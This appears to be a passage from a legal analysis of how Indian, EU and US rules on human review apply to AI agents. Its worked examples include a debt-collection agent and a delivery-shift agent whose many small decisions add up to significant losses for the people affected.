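The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates banks and many other lenders, has binding rules that apply whether software or a person makes the decision. Its 2023 circular on penal charges required late fees to be reasonable and barred lenders from charging interest on them. Lenders also had to tell the borrower about each fee and the reason for it. This notice would help with the agent's 15 late fees, since Article 22 requires no notice of a fee too small to be significant. The RBI's digital lending directions of May 2025 regulate disclosure, data collection and complaints for loans taken out online or through apps, but give borrowers no general right to human review.

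The RBI's principles for AI are recommendations. The RBI issued its final guidance on models on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Under the guidance, lenders should make sure that people can intervene in an AI system, override it, suspend it or switch it off. They should also review its outputs for anomalies and address automation bias and "decision fatigue". They remain accountable for systems they buy from others.

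A lender could follow this advice without having anyone look at a particular borrower's case. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that the June draft called for strong human oversight of all AI-driven decision-making, and for lenders to be able to shut down any model immediately if its outputs were harmful or wrong. This switch is useful if the agent starts charging thousands of customers twice, but it does little for one borrower whose calls the agent keeps postponing, because nobody will shut down the whole system for her. DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body, listed the design of human oversight among the issues on which the draft seemed to invite comment.

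The June draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, says what lenders "should" do, and the RBI's binding directions prevail if the two conflict. An earlier draft from August 2024, the RBI's *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, covered only credit models but was stricter in form. It said lenders "shall" adopt its principles and cited the RBI's statutory powers. An RBI inspector may still criticise a bank for ignoring the 2026 guidance, but a borrower can't rely on it as a right.

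Some of the draft would suit a collections agent well. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan prices. Lenders are to consider how much autonomy an AI model has when they rate its risk, so an agent that charges fees without anyone's approval should receive a higher risk rating than one that only suggests them. A committee of the lender's board has to approve the use of a high-risk model.

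The draft also says that a lender should not use "any model that harms consumer". This rule sets no minimum loss, so it could cover a €420 loss that builds up over six months. But the draft does not define harm, and on a literal reading even a sound credit model harms the applicants it rejects. A more workable test would be whether the model causes losses that a lender could reasonably avoid, such as the extra cost of a payment plan when a cheaper one was available.

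The national AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, also favour human oversight, but they are voluntary.

### The collections agent in India

Suppose the lender in the collections case operates in India and the Act's main duties are in force. Having an employee click "confirm" on the agent's proposals gains the lender nothing under the Act, because the Act's duties don't depend on whether a human reviewed the decision. The accuracy duty could apply to nearly all of the agent's 60 acts, because a late fee, a postponed call and a payment plan can each be a decision that affects the borrower, though the lender might dispute that a routine reminder is one. Article 22 of the GDPR probably covers only the payment plan.

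This wide coverage has limited value because the duty addresses only errors in the data. If two of the 15 late fees resulted from wrongly recorded payment dates, the accuracy duty would help her with €24. The other €396 of her loss could come from decisions based on accurate data. The agent may have accurate figures for her income and debts and still pick a plan that costs €20 a month too much.

The duty to keep data complete could help her more. If the agent's summary leaves out her hospital stay and the lender uses it to refuse a payment pause, she can argue that the lender relied on incomplete data. She wouldn't have to show that the summary was itself a decision, which is uncertain under the SCHUFA ruling, or that the employee who read it failed to review her case properly.

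However, the lender may be able to avoid the accuracy duty. Section 17(1)(a) exempts processing from most of the Act when it is "necessary for enforcing any legal right or claim", such as collecting a debt. Section 17(1)(f) applies the same exemption when a lender checks the finances of someone who has defaulted on a loan from a financial institution. In the Act's illustration, the customer has missed one monthly instalment. Under either exemption, the lender must still keep the data secure and remains responsible for complying with the provisions that still apply, but the duties on accuracy and grievances do not. The borrower also loses her rights of access and correction.

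The borrower's protection depends largely on how strictly the courts read "necessary". A lender needs to use her payment record to demand an overdue instalment. It is less clear why it needs to postpone her call nine times or choose her a more expensive plan, since neither enforces an existing claim. On a strict reading, the Act would still cover the postponements and the choice of plan, but many of the 35 messages would fall outside it. On a broad reading, everything the agent does would count as part of recovering the loan, and she would have almost no protection. The strict reading fits the word "necessary" better, but the question remains open because neither exemption is in force yet.

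Section 17(3) also lets the government exempt certain organisations, including startups, from the duty of accuracy and from access requests. A borrower's rights could therefore depend on whether she borrowed from a bank or from a new lending app.

Even without an exemption, the grievance system is slow for someone losing money in small amounts. The lender has 90 days to respond, and in that time the agent would charge her about seven more late fees, or €84, at its usual rate. Her grievance must also concern the lender's duties over her data or her rights under the Act, and a complaint that the payment plan is too expensive doesn't obviously qualify. Section 15 forbids "false or frivolous" grievances, which might discourage her from contesting each €12 fee, although a small claim isn't necessarily frivolous.

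If the lender's answer doesn't satisfy her, she can complain to the Data Protection Board, which has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend this by up to three months at a time. The Board can issue directions and impose a penalty of up to ₹50 crore (500 million rupees) for breaching the accuracy duty. Any penalty goes to the government. But as of 14 November 2026, the government had not finalised the appointment of a chairperson or members (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The rule that lets companies apply to the Board for registration as "consent managers", which help people manage their consents, had come into force a day earlier (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026).

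Her right of access is also narrower than in Europe. She can ask for a summary of her data and of what the lender does with them, but only if she consented to the processing. The Act does not mention the logic behind a decision. Rule 8(3) requires organisations to keep logs of their processing for at least a year, so a record of the agent's acts should exist. The logs are kept so that the government can demand information, and the rule doesn't entitle her to see them.

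Article 22 protects the borrower better on the payment plan, because the lender needs an exception to automate that choice and she can usually have a person reconsider it. For the other 59 acts, the Indian accuracy duty protects her more than Article 22 does, but the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not a decision is significant. Overall, she is therefore worse off under the Indian law than under the GDPR.

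One advantage of the Indian approach is that the Act gives a lender no reason to stage token reviews like Uber's. But it doesn't encourage the lender to pay for genuine review either, because the lender's duties are the same even if a careful loan officer reviews its decisions.

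## Work, credit, health and online platforms: how sector rules define a human decision

General data protection law uses the same terms for a loan, a job application and a video recommendation. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2018 that organisations use AI in too many ways for one set of rules to fit them all, and that legislators should consider rules for each sector. Such rules now exist for work, credit, health care and online platforms. Some allow only a person to take a particular action, such as closing a worker's account. Others depend on how much a machine's output influenced the result. Still others, such as the US duty to explain a refusal of credit, apply whether software or a person made the decision.

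### Acts that only a person may carry out

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and food couriers. Article 10(5) requires that any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate the contractual relationship or the account" of such a person or "any other decision of equivalent detriment shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary for a contract.

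The Directive does not define how thoroughly the human being must consider the case. On a literal reading, a clerk who confirms 400 suspensions a day without opening a file has taken 400 decisions. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the rule pointless, but it would find less support in the Directive's text than in the guidance on Article 22. The Directive requires competence, training and authority for the staff who oversee and periodically evaluate the platform's systems, and for the contact persons who explain decisions to workers. It also protects the oversight staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which addresses the fear of punishment that kept Polish job-centre staff from overruling their software. It sets no such conditions for the person who decides on a suspension.

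Article 10(5) protects self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because courts often disagree about whether an app's workers are one or the other. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers were independent contractors, and that France had reached a similar conclusion in July 2025.

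Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline still has to rely on the GDPR. Once national law is in place, data protection authorities will enforce the rules on automated systems, with the same maximum fines as under the GDPR.

California has a similar rule for health insurance. When a doctor requests a treatment, the patient's health plan may check whether it is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may "deny or modify" a request on grounds of medical necessity. Other staff may approve requests, so the law requires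 the more expensive reviewers only where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment.

This rule is more precise than the Directive about who the person must be. It also requires individualised determinations for each member of the plan, according to *AI in Medicine* (2024) from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. A physician who signed a list of 200 refusals after reading only the software's recommendations would struggle to show that she had made 200 individual determinations. Under the amended statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01*, the plan must also have a medical director who ensures that the whole review process complies with the law.

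SB 1120 also bars software from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity, which could matter a great deal for an agent. Suppose a doctor requests 12 sessions of physiotherapy, and the plan's agent asks for one more document each week for six weeks. The agent hasn't refused the sessions, and no single request delays them by more than a week. If it keeps asking because it doubts that the patient needs the sessions, it is delaying care on a ground that the law reserves for a clinician. If it is waiting for a missing policy number, the delay has nothing to do with medical necessity and the rule doesn't apply. The patient would need the agent's records to know the reason for the delay. She might have a simpler argument, because the law also forbids a plan's AI tool to harm its members "directly or indirectly", according to the National Law Review's summary, which includes no minimum amount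 of harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a weaker rule for online platforms. A platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account, but it must then let the user complain. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the platform to have suitably qualified people supervise its decisions on complaints and not to make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

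Lawyers can read this as requiring a person to look at every complaint, which would take an enormous amount of labour. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the word "supervision" seems to allow staff a higher-level role. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 complaints in a month and software answers them all, while staff set the software's rules, monitor its error rate and read 300 of the answers. On the article's reading, this could be enough supervision.

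The second half of the provision is the difficulty, because nobody has looked at the other 9,700 complaints. If "solely" means what it means in the GDPR, software alone decided them. The supervisory reading works only if staff who control the process as a whole count as taking part in each decision. The ICO rejects that idea in its draft guidance on British law, which says that spot checks do not make the unchecked decisions human. A court could disagree when applying the DSA, because the DSA mentions supervision and Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

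### How much the machine's output weighs

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. The employer must obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law doesn't require the employer to involve a person in the decision.

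An employer might award applicants up to 40 points for an interview, 30 for references and 30 for a software score. Because the interview carries more weight than the software score, the law doesn't apply unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other criteria. If the employer raises the software score to 50 points, the law applies.

Formal weights can be misleading, though. Suppose the interview is worth 41 points and the software score 40, but interviewers give nearly everyone between 34 and 36, while the software's scores range from 5 to 40. The interview is officially the most important criterion, but the software largely determines who gets the job. The employer already has the data to check for this by measuring how much the results vary with each criterion.

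California's new privacy regulations also refer to replacing human judgement, but they test what the person does instead of how many points the software controls. Automated decision-making technology, in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), is technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". It substantially replaces a human if the business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must:

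- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a recruiter meets these conditions, the rules don't apply to the decision, even if the software score is worth 50 points. The conditions resemble the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement but are clearer on one disputed point, because "any other information" plainly includes facts the software never used. They don't expressly require the reviewer to have enough time.

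The regulations also treat token reviewers differently from the GDPR. If a person takes part in a decision but falls short of the definition, the business must describe that person's role in the notice it gives before using the technology, and again if someone asks how it reached a decision about them. For instance, an employer would have to tell applicants that an employee forwards the software's shortlist to a manager without checking it.

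When the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Further exceptions apply to hiring and to allocating work.

Under the regulations, a decision is significant if it results in "the provision or denial" of certain things, including loans, housing, jobs and health care, regardless of how badly it affects a particular person. Refusing a $50 loan would count just as refusing a mortgage would, whereas Europe's data protection authorities could not settle whether being unable to hire a bike on credit was serious enough for Article 22. The list also includes instalment payment plans. This would seem to help the borrower in the collections case, but California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that lenders hold, because a federal financial privacy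 law already governs it.

An AI agent falls within the regulations if it meets the definition. After the California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its draft, someone objected that companies might call their systems AI to escape the rules. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that replaces human decisions in this way. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

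Colorado's law is due to take effect on the same day. Its legislature passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

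The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This threshold is much lower than New York's. A software score worth 30 points out of 100 would almost certainly meet it. A score worth two points might usually be trivial, but it could decide between candidates with 70 and 71 points. The attorney general may issue rules with examples and presumptions, which would help with cases like this.

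Colorado also uses the phrase "meaningful human review", but for a review that takes place after the decision. If software materially influenced a hiring decision, the law applies however careful the recruiter was. A rejected applicant can ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the result, which Europeans would call human intervention on request. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available "primary evidence", understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". She can still agree with the software, as long as she reaches her own view each time.

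The employer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it could argue for refusing when the amount at stake is small. Applicants can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation first.

The statute excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a human, provided it makes no inference that materially influences the outcome. The collections agent's summary that omitted the borrower's stay in hospital could therefore fall outside the law, although it might influence an employee as much as a low score would. The borrower could argue that choosing what to omit is a judgement about what matters, but the exclusion refers to scores, rankings, recommendations and similar inferences, which do not include omissions.

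### Duties that apply whoever decides

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, or tell her that she can ask for the reasons. The reasons must be specific, and saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender has the same duty whether a loan officer spent an hour on the file or software refused the application in a second. A lender therefore gains nothing by adding a token reviewer, and the same is true under the Reserve Bank of India's rules on late fees.

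The duty to give reasons applies however small the change. Suppose a credit card company's agent cuts a customer's limit by $50 a month for a year, even though she pays on time. Regulation B treats an unfavourable change to an individual account as "adverse action", so she should learn the reasons for each cut. By the end she would have received 12 explanations, but the rule does not require the company to tell her that her limit has fallen by $600 in total.

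Regulation B protects late payers much less, because its definition of adverse action excludes anything a lender does to an account in connection with a default or late payment. Nearly everything the collections agent does is a response to late payment, so the borrower would have no right under this rule to an explanation of the 15 fees.

Specific reasons are also harder to give for an agent's decision than for a score from a simple formula. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. With a ten-input formula, the lender can see which four inputs lowered the applicant's score the most. An agent that read 40 documents and chose what to investigate may have no such list, but the lender must still give the true reasons.

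Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can obtain human intervention if a lender's assessment of whether she can repay "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The intervention includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance for her to state her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

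Because of the word "involves", this right, unlike the one under Article 22, still applies when a loan officer has really weighed the application and used a credit score as only one factor among many. The applicant also does not have to prove that the score determined the refusal, the point on which many claims against SCHUFA failed.

Suppose the software misreads an applicant's monthly income as 1,200 instead of 2,100, and the lender refuses her. In the US, the lender must contact her without being asked, and might tell her that her income was too low for the amount she requested. But it doesn't have to tell her the figure it used, and Regulation B doesn't entitle her to have a person review the decision. In the EU, she can get a review if she asks for one, and the reviewer would have her payslips as well as her objection.

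Colorado comes fairly close to combining them. A lender there will have to send a notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and the borrower can then request human review. The lender doesn't have to send a second notice if the federal one already contains everything that Colorado requires. The statute mentions decisions about "the servicing" of credit, which suggests that some dealings with existing borrowers count as well, possibly including the overpriced payment plan. However, the test for worse terms is a comparison with those "offered to similarly situated consumers", so it may not help the borrower if the agent overcharges everyone in her position by the same €20 a month.

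### An agent that offers fewer and worse shifts

Suppose a food delivery company uses an AI agent to offer shifts to its couriers. In the first week, the agent offers one courier 30 hours, mostly on busy evenings when she earns about €16 an hour. Every week after that, it offers her one hour less and moves some of her time to quieter periods, which lowers her average pay by €0.20 an hour. It never suspends her or closes her account.

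| Week | Hours offered | Average pay per hour | Weekly earnings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30 | €16 | €480 |
| 11 | 20 | €14 | €280 |
| 21 | 10 | €12 | €120 |

Her earnings never fall by more than €22 from one week to the next. By week 21, they have fallen by 75%, and she has earned about €4,050 less than if her first week's shifts had continued.

The table below shows how each rule would apply to her if she worked in the place that it covers.

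| Rule | Part a person must play | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover the shifts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Take the decision | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Doubtful |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Explain, and review on request | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Yes, unless she is a "business user" |
| California's SB 1120 | Deny or modify the care | In force | No, health care only |
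| DSA, Article 20(6) | Supervise complaint decisions | In force | No, content and accounts only |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | In force | No, hiring and promotion only |
| California's privacy regulations | None if the worker gets notice and access | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Yes, if she is an employee |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Review on request | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Perhaps, if she is an employee |
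| US Regulation B | None | In force | No, credit only |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Review on request | Due to apply from 20 November 2026 | No, credit only |

Most of the rules that don't apply here cover subjects other than employment. Local Law 144 does concern employment, but it doesn't apply either. An agent that gave the courier's application a low score might have needed a bias audit, but the same agent can reduce her hours after she is hired without one.

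The Platform Work Directive is the hardest to apply. The courier could argue that the agent has restricted her account, because an account that offers ten poor hours a week is worth much less to her than one that offers 30 good ones. She could also rely on the words "equivalent detriment", which refer to the harm rather than its form. That argument would be strong if the agent had stopped offering her any shifts, since she would be no better off than a courier whose account the company had suspended.

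The company has a good answer in the Directive's definition of automated decision-making systems, which lists decisions on "access to and the organisation of work assignments" and on earnings separately from decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Article 10(5) requires a human to make only the account and contract decisions and any others that are equally harmful. The legislature evidently knew that software allocates work and chose to let it continue. It's also hard to point to a decision in any one week that harmed the courier as much as a suspension would, since losing €22 isn't equivalent to losing her job. Her claim under Article 10(5) therefore depends on whether a court would consider the losses from all the weeks together.

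Article 11 is more useful to her because it gives her a right to an explanation of "any decision taken or supported by an automated decision-making system". The definition covers systems that the company uses for decisions that significantly affect workers, including decisions about work assignments and earnings. Once a system qualifies, the wording of Article 11 doesn't require her to show that a particular week's offer was significant. She can therefore ask about a single lost hour, and the company must give her access to a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it.

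She can also request a review of the offer, and the company must reply within two weeks. If she asks in week 11, she may get an answer in week 13, when her weekly earnings have fallen from €280 to about €245. If a decision infringes her rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of the decision, so the deadline for the correction can pass before the reply is due. Even then, the company must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system. That would help this courier more than recovering one hour from week 11.

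Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, broadly professionals who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform. A self-employed driver who carries passengers might be one. A courier who works shifts for the delivery company has a better argument that she isn't, but that argument weakens the more independent a court finds her to be. The earlier regulation entitles business users to reasons when a platform restricts, suspends or terminates their service, so a worker excluded from Article 11 would again have to show that poor shifts amount to a restriction.

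In California, the courier avoids her main difficulty if she is an employee, because the privacy regulations list "allocation or assignment of work for employees" as a significant decision and set no minimum number of hours. Each weekly offer counts, even one that cuts her hours by only one, unless a manager who understands the agent's output analyses it and can change the rota. If she is a contractor, that wording doesn't cover her. But the provision also lists "per-assignment compensation", apparently without limiting it to employees, so she might still have rights if the agent sets her pay for each delivery.

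But the rights she gains are limited. She can't opt out if the company uses the agent solely to allocate work or pay, as long as the agent does this properly and without unlawful discrimination. The company can also give her one notice about its regular use of the agent instead of a new one each week. She can ask how the agent reached its results, but a company that has used the technology on her more than four times in a year may answer with a summary of the past 12 months. This is one of the few provisions in these laws that covers repeated decisions together. The summary could reveal a gradual decline if it listed her hours for each week, which would take no more work than reporting an average. But the company might report only that the agent offered her an average of 20 hours a week, which would be accurate and would hide the fall from 30 to 10.

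Colorado's law covers a "decision, determination, or action", which suits an agent better than a rule about decisions alone. For work, it covers only employment "that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", so an independent contractor has no claim. It also excludes "routine scheduling" unless the scheduling materially influences pay or access to work. An employer could describe each of the agent's weekly rotas as routine scheduling. The employee would reply that the rotas determine her pay and that the statute counts a decision that "materially reduces" pay as an adverse outcome. If the attorney general compares each rota with the one before, each comparison will show a fall in her weekly earnings of about 4.5% to 11%, and the employer can argue every time that the change isn't material. It could hardly argue that if the comparison were between week 1 and week 21.

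## Whether small decisions are judged one by one or together

The food delivery courier has a weak complaint about any single week and a strong one about the whole period. The borrower in the collections case is in much the same position. A company that uses an agent would therefore want a court to look at one act at a time, and it could argue as follows:

1. The law applies its tests to each decision separately.
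2. Each of the agent's acts is too minor to be a significant decision.
3. Nothing in the law tells a court to add minor acts together.
4. So the company owes the customer no human review.

The law's wording gives this argument some support, because Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's Article 22A both refer to a decision in the singular. The closest precedents are Dutch rulings from 2021 and 2023 on the taxi apps Uber and Ola. Their software is not an agent, but it raises the same problem because it assigns and prices work ride by ride.

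### What counts as one decision

The singular doesn't settle how much counts as one decision. When the collections agent charges its fifteenth late fee, the fees can be described as 15 decisions, or as a single decision to charge the borrower every time, carried out 15 times. The agent's records may support one description over the other. If its plan from the first week reads "charge fees and delay call-backs until she pays", the later fees and delays carry out a choice it had already made. If the agent weighed her latest message before each charge, the case for separate decisions is stronger.

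The GDPR defines processing as an operation or a "set of operations", so the processing behind a decision can consist of many steps. The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the term broadly in SCHUFA, but that case concerned one score that led to one refusal. Neither the legislation nor the ruling settles whether a set of small acts can together be one decision.

Regulators have started to consider agents, but mostly in general terms. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats an agent as a means of processing data. An agent can be used in several kinds of processing, and can share the work in any of them with other systems or a human operator. The guidance has separate headings for "Article 22 of the GDPR" and "Other automated actions", which implies that some of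 what an agent does falls outside the article. That must be right for an act such as looking up a phone number. It is harder to say whether enough of these other actions can together amount to a decision under Article 22.

*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the UK regulator the ICO's January 2026 report on agents, discusses the number of acts more directly. It warns that agents need more actions and decisions to achieve a goal, which could leave less opportunity for meaningful human intervention and correction, and that unintended harm may last longer before anyone notices it. But this warning is about practice. The report's legal analysis still refers to agents making "legal or significant decisions", and leaves unclear whether 60 minor acts could together count as one.

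### The Uber and Ola rulings

In the Dutch cases, British drivers asked Uber and Ola how their software worked, hoping to use the answers to prove that they were employees (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). The drivers' right to an explanation depended on whether the software made decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The Amsterdam District Court mostly ruled against the drivers in March 2021. It held that the Uber drivers had not adequately explained why being matched with passengers affected them significantly. It found that Ola's software for assigning trips and profiling drivers' earnings had some effect on their behaviour, but that the drivers had not proved the effect was significant. Both findings were about what the drivers had shown, so they don't establish that assigning rides never has a significant effect.

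The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of this on 4 April 2023. The table follows *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl 2022), which also covers the 2023 rulings although it appears in a journal's 2022 volume.

| What the software did | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched drivers with passengers (Uber and Ola) | Not significant | Significant |
| Set the price of rides, and so drivers' pay (Uber) | Not significant | Significant |
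| Profiled earnings to award bonuses (Ola) | Not significant | Significant |
| Temporarily blocked accounts over suspected fraud (Uber) | Not significant | Significant |
| Imposed penalties and deductions (Ola) | Significant | Significant |
| Alerted staff to possible safety problems (Ola) | Not significant | Not significant |

Both courts relied on the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, which shows how little those guidelines settle.

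According to Hiessl, the Court of Appeal reasoned that these decisions were highly relevant to whether working as a platform driver was viable at all. No single ride matters that much, since a driver who misses a £9 fare can take the next one. The reasoning therefore makes most sense if the court was considering how the software treats a driver over time.

But this does not amount to a rule that minor effects add up. Hiessl does not describe the court calculating what any driver lost over a month or a year, or stating that minor decisions become significant once there are enough of them. The court also noted that the companies had suspended or deregistered some of the drivers in the case and stopped offering rides to others. A later court could therefore read the ruling narrowly, as holding that matching is significant because it can cut a driver off completely. On that reading, the ruling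 would help a courier who received no shifts more than one who lost an hour a week.

The court could also look at the software as a whole more easily because the drivers were asking for explanations. Metikoš (2023) writes in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22. The court therefore had to apply the test of significance, and it granted most of the requests, including those about matching, pricing and fraud scores. But a company can explain its pricing method once for thousands of rides. If the drivers had instead asked the court to declare particular payments unlawful, the court would have found it harder to avoid saying whether the decision was one payment or all of them.

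Other European authorities have been even less explicit. According to Hiessl, Italy's data protection authority found that the systems the delivery companies Glovo and Deliveroo used to book shifts and assign orders significantly affected riders, but the authority gave little explanation. A court in Hanover considered Amazon software that moves warehouse workers between tasks, but did not discuss Article 22 in relation to it. Hiessl suggests that the court may have thought the effect of each move too small for Article 22 to apply. Unlike Uber's drivers, the workers were employees whom Amazon was entitled to reassign.

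### A single ride and a year of rides

Data from Uber drivers show how much can depend on whether decisions are judged one by one or together. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records the drivers had obtained through access requests. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, where its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's fee separately for each trip.

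In the following year, Uber's median share rose, and its share of some trips reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour, although a few earned more. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work. A driver would have found it hard to discover this from her own phone, because the app didn't show what the passenger had paid. Binns and colleagues conclude that the effects are hard to assess without studying both single trips and totals, over time and across many drivers.

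Uber has used totals in its own defence. When the media reported that its share could be as high as 47%, a spokesman answered that this was not so "when averaged out over the week". That is reasonable, since one expensive trip may be unrepresentative. But if a week is the fair period for judging Uber's share, a driver can fairly ask a court to judge her loss over more than one trip.

A Dutch court may soon have to decide whether to judge small decisions one by one or together. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Worker Info Exchange (WIE) International, a foundation that represents drivers, had sued Uber in the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In a published extract from the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when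 its software assigns rides and sets the driver's pay for each one. Unlike the claimants in the earlier cases, the foundation is asking the court to stop the practice and award compensation.

The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to make a provisional estimate of the losses. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% had lost an average of €7,508. These are the claimant's figures, and the averages cover only drivers whose income fell. The average loss across all the British drivers in the data is at most about £3,560 a year, and is lower if some of them gained.

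For a driver who completes 2,500 trips a year, a loss of £5,337 a year is about £2.13 a trip. A court would reject the claim if it asked whether losing £2.13 is as serious as losing a legal right, but probably not if it asked the same question about £5,337 a year. The writ describes Uber's decisions ride by ride and the drivers' losses year by year, so the claim is much stronger if the court judges the decisions by their combined effect over a year.

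### Whether every act is minor

The company's argument also works only if none of its agent's acts is significant. But the collections agent's overpriced payment plan is probably significant, and its late fees may be too.

Ola's software imposed a financial penalty on a driver when it classified a ride as invalid. The District Court rejected most of the drivers' other claims, but it held that these penalties affected them significantly. Gellert and colleagues explain that the court held this because a penalty altered the driver's rights under the agreement with Ola, and they mention no minimum amount. By the same reasoning, each €12 late fee could count as a significant effect.

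The lender would answer that Ola took money the drivers had earned, whereas the borrower had agreed to pay a fee whenever she was late. That distinction is fair if the fee depends only on the date. It is less convincing if the agent waives fees for borrowers it rates as cooperative, because the charge then depends on the agent's assessment of her.

If the borrower won this point, Article 22 would cover the whole €420 without anyone adding anything up. She would still have no claim about the nine postponed call-backs, even if an early call would have prevented most of the fees.

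### Whether a court needs permission to add acts together

Article 22 does not mention a series of acts. Legislators who want courts to consider repeated behaviour sometimes say so. English harassment law, for example, applies to a "course of conduct", which generally requires at least two incidents. California's privacy regulations also have a special rule for repeated use. A lender could argue that the EU's legislature would have included similar wording if it had wanted courts to judge decisions together.

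On the other hand, nothing requires a court to ignore the agent's earlier acts. Whether an act has a significant effect depends on the person's circumstances, and the earlier acts are part of those circumstances. A borrower charged a tenth €12 late fee has already paid €108 in fees. If a €12 fee can be significant for a borrower with €15 left until payday, it is no less significant when the agent's earlier fees are the reason she has only €15.

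In this modest form of accumulation, the court still assesses one act at a time but takes the earlier ones into account. This needs no new legal rule, and a company would find it hard to object, since the alternative is to assess the tenth fee as if the first nine had never happened. But it helps only with later acts, so the borrower might get a review of the tenth fee while the first nine remain too minor to qualify.

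A bolder approach would treat the whole series as the decision. The best argument for this is that companies could otherwise escape the law by dividing a serious act into small ones. A €180 charge might be significant for a poor borrower, but an agent could take the same sum in 15 smaller charges. The CJEU was worried about a similar gap when it refused to let a credit agency and a lender divide one decision between them. But paying €180 over six months is usually easier than paying it in one day, so a court that looks at the total should also consider how long the person had to pay it.

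### When the series ends in a default

Suppose the collections case ends with the lender reporting the borrower to a credit agency. The lender's policy is to register a default when arrears reach €500. After six months she owes €560, made up of €380 in missed instalments and €180 in late fees. The agent prepares the report and a manager signs it.

The registration is almost certainly significant, because other lenders may refuse her for years. The Dutch ruling on the SyRI welfare fraud system supports this. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the court also gave weight to the fact that risk reports were included in a register.

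On the act-by-act approach, the main question is therefore whether the manager was meaningfully involved in the registration. If she signs 80 reports an hour, she wasn't, and the lender needs an exception under Article 22. But suppose she carefully confirms that each payment was late, that the contract allows each fee and that €560 is more than €500, and then signs.

Her calculation is correct, but it doesn't show how the borrower came to owe so much. Removing any one of the fees would have left arrears of €548, still enough for the lender to register the default, but removing any six would have left €488, which was too little. A manager who checks the fees one by one will find nothing to correct, because the problem appears only in the account's history.

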